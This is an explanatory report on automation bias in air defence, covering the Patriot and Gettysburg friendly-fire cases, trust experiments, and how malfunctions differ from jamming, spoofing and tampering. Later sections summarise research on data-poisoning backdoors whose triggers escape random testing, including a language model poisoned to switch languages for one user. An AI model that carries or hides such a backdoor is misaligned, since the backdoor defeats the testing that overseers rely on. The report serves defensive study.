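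US air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 with the Patriot missile system and in 2024 from the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries the Aegis system. Both systems are automated, but they classify tracks using rules that engineers wrote, not modern machine learning. People can therefore rely too much on a machine that has no neural network.

### The Patriot shootdowns

An engineer at Patriot's manufacturer told John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for over 35 years, that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are far more objects to confuse with a missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that when the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

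That changed in 1991, when crews switched the mode on because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for manual control. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very pleased with the system. Hawley warned against this confidence in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified the second as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and shot it down, according to the British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004). Both crew members died. The soldiers believed a missile was coming for them and had to decide before it arrived. Hawley does not say how many seconds they had, but a missile flying at 900 metres per second would cover 45 kilometres in 50 seconds. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school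 later described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Commanders reacted by keeping the launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, this officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would fire by itself. One launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The pilot was killed.

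The Tornado's crew died because soldiers accepted a wrong classification, which fits the usual meaning of automation bias. The F/A-18 case fits less clearly, because the officer took the false track seriously but had not yet decided to shoot. The more important mistake there was misjudging what the machine would do next.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found three shortfalls behind the shootdowns:

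- The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, in two fatal errors, two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. An error rate of about one in 20,000 flights makes the system look almost perfect, but two of the crews' 11 engagements (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. If the software had caused nine such errors, or about one in 4,500 flights, half of all engagements would have been against friendly aircraft.

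The crews had little chance to learn this from experience. About 60 Patriot units took part, so at least 58 of them shot down no friendly aircraft during the war. Crews could also see that the system worked against real missiles. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

Training made the problem worse. After 1991 the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, and Hawley writes that it taught rote drills at the expense of critical thinking. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied". Operators who have never practised questioning the system's classifications are unlikely to start in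 a moment of panic.

### Who was to blame for the Patriot shootdowns?

The official answers differed. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed procedure in what it believed was self-defence. The British defence ministry also mentioned an IFF failure, but added that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. For the F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because the officer had not aborted the interceptor in flight.

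Central Command's explanation is that the Tornado's transponder was silent. This explains why the aircraft did not identify itself as friendly, but not why the software mistook it for a missile.

Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the board already knew the outcome when it judged what they should have noticed. His account is more credible because he gave the warning 11 years earlier. A senior technical investigator told him that the old paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley has an obvious interest in repeating this, and the Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Still, a weapon that fires when somebody says "ready" would probably have surprised another officer eventually.

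The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The Army later added more oversight of each engagement and began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests when events did not go as planned.

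### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It had been back with the group for only a few days. It had operated with the group for seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy investigation released in December 2025.

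Two of the systems that should have shown the crew which aircraft were friendly had been failing for weeks. One was Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The other was IFF, which failed on and off. Sometimes the display showed old replies, sometimes it did not show replies in the newest code, and sometimes the replies did not match the tracks that the ships shared.

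On 21 December 2024, the group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the mission. According to Air Force Times, the attack began at about 5 p.m., and Link 16 was down from about six until just after nine. The Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than expected, so the group reassigned some of its jets to defence. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

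As the jets returned to the carrier, the cruiser's control room changed shifts. The sailors taking over the displays did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar plane overhead was having radar trouble too. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two approaching F/A-18s therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

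At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, early on 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg fired the first of two missiles. One destroyed an F/A-18 just after its two crew members had ejected. The second jet's crew switched on the afterburners and watched the other missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

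The captain decided to fire, and the investigation attributes the shots to that decision, not to Aegis acting by itself. Human approval gave the pilots little protection because the captain and Aegis were using the same wrong information.

### What a missing IFF reply means

The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. That belief changed the meaning of everything on the screen. Suppose (the figures are invented) that of 100 tracks approaching a ship, 90 are friendly and 10 are hostile. A working IFF system gets a reply from 98 per cent of friends and never from an enemy. If IFF is down, nobody replies. The chance that a silent track is friendly then depends heavily on whether the operator thinks IFF is working:

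| Chance that IFF is down | Chance that a silent track is friendly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

Watchstanders should treat a silent track as probably hostile if they are sure that IFF works, but not if they know that it has failed every few days. Even a 10 per cent chance of a failure makes the track as likely to be a friend as an enemy. The watchstanders on Gettysburg may have reasoned sensibly from the false assumption that IFF was reliable, which a single sentence at the shift change could have corrected.

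This is silent degradation, in which part of a system stops working properly but the display doesn't clearly show it. A complete, permanent failure would have been safer, because the crew would soon have noticed that no aircraft was answering. An intermittent fault still produces enough good replies to keep operators confident in the system.

### The captain and the software

Investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". They said he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes them as calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", though The War Zone has "responsible" instead of "reasonable". The investigators also criticised crew members throughout the chain of command for relying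 too much on the ship's technology. The Navy removed the captain from command about a month after the shootdown.

But Navy officers also told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", not confined to Gettysburg or to cruisers. The Navy has spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis, and it has started 15 training initiatives. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, weak "backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention the software trouble.

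The crew was arguably partly responsible. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, and the accounts of the investigation include no similar shootdown by the others. A fault that many ships share can explain why the jets appeared as unknown, but it can't fully explain why this ship fired at them. The investigators also cited several pieces of evidence that the jets were friendly and concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the risk from the faulty equipment.

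Several watchstanders knew that IFF often failed, but nobody had properly reported this up the chain, so the captain may not have known. The Navy blacked out so much of the published report that outsiders cannot tell how much the captain personally knew. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted a share of the blame and wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. The full investigation assigns responsibility to both people and equipment, and its division is largely persuasive. The press summary's account is unpersuasive because it would lead a reader to conclude that better training alone could prevent the next shootdown.

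*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts more of the blame on designers. It argues that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. This argument fits Patriot's automatic mode quite well, but it fits Gettysburg less well, since the Navy is correcting the software after decades of service and a better handover between shifts would not have required a new design.

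Simply telling crews to trust the machine less would not be safe either. In 1988 another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Following random advice

Experimenters can use simulated targets to test whether better advice would change an operator's decision, which investigators can't do after a real shootdown. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each picture marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

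A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant, who could change the answer before deciding whether to launch a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes. Its advice was random, and it disagreed in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, so they would take the task seriously.

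| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| First answer correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw | 62% | 67% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the first experiment, the robot had the same effect whether it stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second, a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box changed people's answers 65 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a talking humanoid did. So operators can defer to a weapon in this way even if it has no face or voice.

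People who gave in to the robot had been less confident in their first answer (49 per cent on average) than people who stood firm (66 per cent). Participants also gave in less often when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

"Overtrust" may be a slightly harsh word for this. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could judge the robot only by how often it agreed with them. An adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time would have agreed with the students in about 68 per cent of rounds, and in about one session in six it would have disagreed with them in at least six of the 12 rounds. The students could therefore hardly have worked out that the advice was worthless, and taking a second opinion on a half-remembered picture is not foolish in itself.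 The experiments do show how readily people assume that an unknown machine is competent, even with lives supposedly at stake.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military targeting and that it should be repeated with trained personnel. In both the task and air defence, however, the operator has to decide before finding out whether the system is right.

### Does experience help?

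Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect of experience with a much larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

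People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong, and this automation bias levelled off among those with the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a one-hour introduction to a smart sight could make them more likely to trust it when it is wrong than no introduction would. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts. It also compared people who already differed in experience, and did not train anyone.

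In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, rounds with wrong advice only (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
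| Did not switch to a correct answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also changed their answer more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it had not (4.6 per cent). For the public, the two figures were almost the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public. That is possible, but the cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft. The public did barely better than chance during practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but it may still reflect other differences between the groups, or the three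 years between the surveys, during which most people became more familiar with AI.

The last row of the table needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues call these cases algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the percentages seem to include people who had the right answer from the start and so had no reason to switch. Each participant had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so 702 people should produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 1,592, which leaves no room for excluding rounds in which the person already agreed with the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that confidence in one's first answer could explain some of the cases. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower than 45 per cent.

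The experiment also measured only errors of commission. The Gettysburg watchstanders' mistake was closer to an error of omission, because nothing on the display warned them that IFF was failing. The cadets' good results therefore do not show that they would have noticed the failure.

### Why rare failures are hard to guard against

Operators pay less attention to a system that has worked well for a long time. Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours in case it goes wrong, and that operators who rarely act for themselves are slower to notice a problem and take over, and may lose the skill to do so. In his view, an automatic weapon with a badly trained crew is fully autonomous in practice, regardless of the rules on human control. Experiments support part of his argument. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with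 an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, cites a stronger claim by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because systems that fail more often keep people alert. Each error is more dangerous when operators are less alert, but the total harm is not necessarily greater. Suppose one system errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and its alert operators catch 80 of the errors. Another errs once in 1,000 cases, and its bored operators miss it. The second system is still safer, because one error gets through instead of 20. An army would be wrong to prefer the less reliable system, or to count on the operators of the more reliable one to catch its remaining error.

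Time pressure also matters, because if the track is a missile, the crew may not live to finish checking it. In the Patriot campaign, nine of 11 engagements were against real missiles. A crew that knew this and had no time to ask anyone might reasonably have fired. Good judgement could have helped more earlier, when people chose the mode, set up safe return routes for aircraft and arranged for another radar to confirm a track.

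### How trust can collapse after one error and survive another

The students in Dzindolet's study lost trust in their aid after seeing when it was wrong. Holbrook's participants deferred to random advice, but they never found out when it was wrong, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Operators can lose trust in a system only over errors they notice. Suppose a system gives 200 outputs and 10 are wrong, but the operator finds out about only one of them. The system is 95 per cent reliable but looks 99.5 per cent reliable. The operator may lose a great deal of trust over that one error, perhaps more than is warranted, but none over the other nine. For instance, if an air-defence system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and a missile hits it, the operator sees a hostile symbol vanish, which at first looks like a success.

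Operators can distrust a weapon for the wrong failures. The same people may lose trust in a rifle sight that visibly misses because of bad luck, but keep trusting an identification friend or foe (IFF) system whose errors go unnoticed. Repairing trust after a visible miss does nothing about those unnoticed errors.

People can also distrust an automatic function and still leave it on. After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot's commanders no longer trusted the automatic mode to fire without a second look. But they left the mode on and put the launchers on standby, so preventing an unchecked launch depended on everyone remembering that switching the launchers to "ready" would let the system fire automatically.

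Researchers have not followed the same military operators through both kinds of error. An experiment could give trained crews an aid with a fixed error rate and show them some of its mistakes immediately and the rest only at the end. If this explanation is right, the crews' reliance on the aid should depend on the errors they saw rather than on its actual error rate.

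## How can a malfunction be told from jamming, deception or tampering?

Ordinary malfunctions hid friendly jets from the crew of the Gettysburg, but an enemy could try to cause the same symptoms on purpose. If a crew mistakes jamming for a fault, it sends a working drone for repair and loses the next one in the same place. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may wait for better conditions while the fault remains.

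An enemy can interfere with an AI-assisted weapon in many places. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model" and lists the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the communication links.

### Jammed links and false positions

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a radio link uses, so the video breaks up or the drone stops responding. A broken antenna or a hill in the way looks much the same to the pilot, but the receiver's measurements can differ. Those two faults reduce the received power and leave the background noise about the same, while jamming raises the noise. Jamming also usually disrupts other radios on the same band, and the link tends to recover once the drone leaves the jammed area.

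The crew can't always make this comparison, because the jamming may affect only the drone's receiver. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. If a jammer is one kilometre from the drone and ten from the crew, its signal is therefore 100 times weaker at the crew's antenna than at the drone, and may not stand out there. The drone measured the noise, but a crash usually destroys that measurement. If a single drone goes silent ten kilometres away, the crew may be unable to tell a jammer from a loose connector. The cause of the HX-2's unstable video in Ukraine was similarly unclear.

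Spoofing means transmitting imitation satellite signals so that a receiver computes a wrong position. A jammed receiver normally reports that it has no position, but a spoofed one may show a full set of satellites and report the wrong position with high confidence. The munition then flies accurately to the wrong place. A mistyped coordinate has the same result, so an investigator should first check what the operator entered.

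The best sign of spoofing is disagreement between sensors. Besides satellite navigation, many munitions estimate their movement with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal. If the satellite position jumps 500 metres in a second while the inertial sensors record steady flight, the satellite position is wrong. If the satellite positions of several drones jump at the same moment, spoofing is much more likely than a broken receiver.

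But inertial estimates drift. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. When the two positions separate slowly, either could be wrong, and the log may not be enough to tell which.

### Decoys and misleading patterns

A weapon that attacks a decoy may be working perfectly. When the software locks on to an inflatable tank and the munition strikes it, the crew records a hit. Decoys can raise a weapon's reported hit rate while reducing the damage it does. Because the strike log looks the same as one for a real tank, evidence of the decoy has to come from another source, such as a heat camera that shows a cold engine or a second drone that films collapsed fabric afterwards. The heat reading is not conclusive, since a real tank parked for hours is also cold and a heater can warm a decoy.

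Other deceptions work only on learned perception. A printed patch may make a detector miss a truck that a person can easily see. DARPA's *GARD* describes how changes too small for people to notice can alter a classifier's answer, and adds that newer attacks have needed less and less knowledge of the software they target.

The operator sees no box, or a wrong label, on an object in full view. If the weapon saved its images, an investigator can cover the pattern and replay them, as in the earlier bird example. If the software then finds the truck, the pattern contributed to the error. This does not prove intent, because a shadow or an ordinary camouflage net can also confuse a detector. Finding the same odd pattern on several vehicles that the software missed would be much stronger evidence of intent.

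Comparing two kinds of sensor can help reveal deception, since a pattern printed to mislead a colour camera may have little effect on a heat camera. But sensors also disagree because of ordinary errors. As an invented example, suppose each camera misidentifies 5 per cent of objects, independently of the other, and has only two labels to choose from. The cameras then disagree on 9.5 per cent of objects even without any enemy action. If 1 per cent of objects carry a misleading pattern, and 90 per cent of those patterns cause a disagreement, only about 9 per cent of all disagreements come from deception. A disagreement is a good reason to look at the target again, but the cause is usually an ordinary error.

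Agreement between two sensors does not rule out deception either, because an enemy may deceive both. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the programme's test attackers to consider effects on several sensors. Its examples are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and heat cameras.

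### Two drones in the same valley

Time and place are often the most useful evidence, because separate ordinary faults have no reason to coincide. Suppose a crew launches two drones of the same model, and both fail over the same valley within five minutes. The crew makes these assumptions:

- There is a 5 per cent chance that a jammer covers the valley, in which case each drone fails 80 per cent of the time.
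- There is a 5 per cent chance that the drones' new software has a defect, in which case each fails 40 per cent of the time.
- Otherwise (90 per cent), each drone fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other.

Both drones would fail 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) from separate ordinary faults, 64 per cent of the time under jamming, and 16 per cent of the time with the software defect. The crew multiplies each figure by the starting chance of that explanation, which gives 0.009, 0.032 and 0.008. These add up to 0.049, so the chance of jamming is now 0.032/0.049, or 65 per cent.

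| What the crew knows | Jamming | Software defect | Separate faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| One drone failed | 27% | 13% | 60% |
| Both drones failed | 65% | 16% | 18% |
| A different make then fails there too | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| A different make flies there normally instead | 29% | 33% | 37% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

The chance of a shared cause rises from 10 per cent to 40 per cent after one failure and 82 per cent after two. The last two rows assume that the other make has different software, is just as vulnerable to the jammer and, like the original, fails 10 per cent of the time when it isn't jammed. Flying the other make helps distinguish the two causes because a jammer affects any drone flying in the valley, while a software defect affects drones running that version wherever they fly. The crew could also fly the original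 model somewhere else. A fuller table would include bad weather, which can also bring down several drones at once without any hostile act.

This calculation applies to a crew that launched two drones and lost both. A headquarters searching a whole day's records will almost certainly find failures close together in time, even if they are unrelated. If its units fly 200 drones in ten hours and 10 per cent fail independently, about 20 will fail. The chance that at least two of them fail within five minutes of each other is 97 per cent, although they may be far apart on the map.

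### Intrusions that look like ordinary crashes

An intruder in a weapon's computer may cause only symptoms that the crew already knows. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 in which teams attacked American weapons under development. The teams found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the major programmes tested. One team rebooted a system to interrupt its mission, but the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

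In another test, the intrusion alarm detected the attackers, but it was always "red" and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Several systems logged the attack, but nobody reviewed the logs. One team took over the operators' terminals, saw what they were seeing and could manipulate the system. A crew in that position can't rely on its own display to tell whether somebody has tampered with the weapon.

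These tests are old, and the weapons may have improved since, but frequent ordinary faults in any weapon make attacks harder to recognise. If a system crashes on 30 per cent of days without an attack and 90 per cent of days with one, a crash only triples the odds that it has been attacked. If it crashes on just 1 per cent of days without an attack, a crash multiplies those odds by 90.

### What a software signature proves

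An unauthorised software change can leave clear evidence if the weapon checks its software before running it. A typical check works like this:

1. The manufacturer finishes a version and computes a hash, the short code described earlier, from the program and the trained model.
2. It signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that it keeps in a protected device.
3. Each weapon stores the matching public key where ordinary software cannot overwrite it. The public key can verify a signature but cannot create one.
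4. When the weapon starts, a small separate program computes the hash again from the files actually in memory.
5. This program uses the public key to verify that the signature belongs to that hash. If anybody has changed the files, the check fails and the weapon refuses to load them or warns the crew.
6. The weapon compares the version number with the oldest one the service still allows. An outdated version has a valid signature too, so without this step somebody could reinstall a known fault.

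The checking program has to be separate because altered software could simply display the approved version number.

A failed check proves that the weapon's files differ from the approved ones, but not that anyone tampered with them, because a worn memory chip or an interrupted update can also change files. An engineer can look for the cause by comparing the files with the approved copy. Missing data at the end of a file suggests an interrupted update, while a working program with one altered function suggests that somebody changed it deliberately.

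A weapon can pass the signature check and still have been tampered with. The check does not cover settings stored outside the signed files, and it cannot detect tampering by an intruder who has stolen the private key or who alters the program after it has started. Most importantly, it confirms only that the weapon is running the approved model, which may itself be unsound. If somebody corrupted the training data before the manufacturer signed the model, every weapon will pass.

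### Behaviour that test shots don't trigger

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. Performance tests can reveal sabotage fairly easily. Subversion is harder to find because security tools can flag a changed line of code, but poisoned training data leaves no such line. One of the paper's examples is a military system trained to avoid attacking targets that carry certain visual markers. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the condition that sets it off is its trigger.

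Random testing works reasonably well for faults that occur at random, but an attacker can choose a condition that the testers are unlikely to create. Suppose a marking that triggers a backdoor appears on one vehicle in 1,000. A test of 300 shots at randomly chosen vehicles has a 74 per cent chance of never including it. If the testers use only their own trucks, and none carries the marking, even a million shots will not reveal the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, so that they stay inactive during the developer's tests.

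Tests of the training data can also fail. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then gave it 500 corrupted examples, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". They also included correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then put the patch on other pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never been corrupted in training.

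| Added to the training data | Patched 5, 6, 8 and 9 read as "7" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| 9,000 correct digits from 0 to 4, without the trigger patch | 60.5% |
| 9,000 correct digits of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

So adding clean data made the backdoor much stronger, provided the clean pictures resembled the corrupted ones. Without the patch, the network read at most 0.3 per cent of the test digits as "7", so an ordinary test would have found almost nothing wrong. But even when the clean data was left out, patched digits from 0 to 4 almost always became "7". A tester who knew about the patch could have found the backdoor easily.

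Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They told one model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

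Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the corrupted examples, so training cannot separate them. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't call for the unwanted behaviour, which leaves the trigger. A simple statistical model gives the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of corrupted examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the corrupted ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 corrupted examples on their own give 3 per cent, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives 76 per cent. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the pattern, so the good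 fit is not independent confirmation.

An army could run into this problem if it buys labelled pictures from a contractor, trains a trial detector on them alone and finds nothing unusual. Mixing them with its own clean pictures might then create the backdoor. Nobody has shown this with a weapon. The experiments used two small language models and a digit classifier, and Clarke and colleagues did not test full retraining of larger models. With a simpler training method, the number lists had no effect. A patch in a fixed corner is also much easier to learn than a marking on a moving vehicle seen from changing angles.

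The results could apply to weapons even though the models tested were small, because the recognition software on a cheap drone is small too. In larger language models, Souly and others (2025), whom Clarke and colleagues cite, found that about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The research shows that tests can miss a backdoor, but it does not estimate how often real weapons contain one.

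After an unexplained miss, a backdoor would look like any other recognition error. An engineer who suspects part of the training data can retrain the model without it and test the new model on the recorded pictures. If the error disappears, that data probably contributed, although a contractor's honest labelling mistakes could have the same effect. Without the pictures or the training data, the engineer may have no evidence.

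### What GARD and SABER have published

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) developed defences against attacks on machine learning, and its published results are mainly tools. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, training material, and APRICOT, a collection of pictures for studying physical patches. Armory lets researchers repeat an attack and vary the scene, which helps show whether a defence works only against the example it was built for, according to DARPA (2021). DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March that DARPA had passed the new defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

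These tools make it easier to test a weapon's software, but they don't certify any particular weapon. DARPA's *SABER* says researchers had usually tested attacks in simulations or under tightly controlled physical conditions, not in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) similarly argues that testing a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves against an active adversary.

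SABER is building a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. According to SIGNAL Media, the plan was to spend four months preparing, nine months on exercises with ground vehicles and then a similar period on drones. The team combines misleading objects, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, which makes its exercises more realistic than a test of the image software alone. In February 2026 DARPA was still awarding contracts, including one for $3.9 million described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results, so outsiders can't yet learn from SABER how often such attacks succeed in the field.

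### Can the supplier change a model in use?

A supplier has legitimate access to software that an intruder would have to break into. That access became an issue in a 2026 legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In a March filing, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behavior before or during military operations, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

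Anthropic replied that it had no visibility into its models, no technical control over them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It also said the Pentagon could test models before deployment. A federal judge largely agreed in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" back-door access to deployed models. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

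In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The judges ruled two to one under a different and broader law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

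The two rulings are compatible on the technical question, because a supplier may be unable to change the version in use but still decide how the next one behaves. The case concerned a general language model, but the same applies to a rifle sight or a drone. If the weapon downloads updates by itself, its behaviour can change overnight without the crew's knowledge. The manufacturer cannot install a new version alone if the weapon accepts only files that both the manufacturer and the armed service have signed.

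The service then has to decide how long to hold an update back. Officials from one American weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but that testing a patch fully could take months. While the patch is being tested, the weapon still has a weakness for which the manufacturer has already released a fix.

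## What must be shown before a weapon is issued or updated?

How long a service should hold back an update depends on what it has to prove about the new version. The main American and British rules describe the kinds of evidence a weapon needs but let officials decide how much is enough. Neither rule sets a minimum hit rate or a number of test shots.

### Binding duties and guidance

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may track them, time the shot or steer the munition at the end of its flight. A locking rifle sight, or an HX-2 whose pilot confirms the target, would normally be semi-autonomous. But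 the directive excludes unguided munitions, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a rifle.

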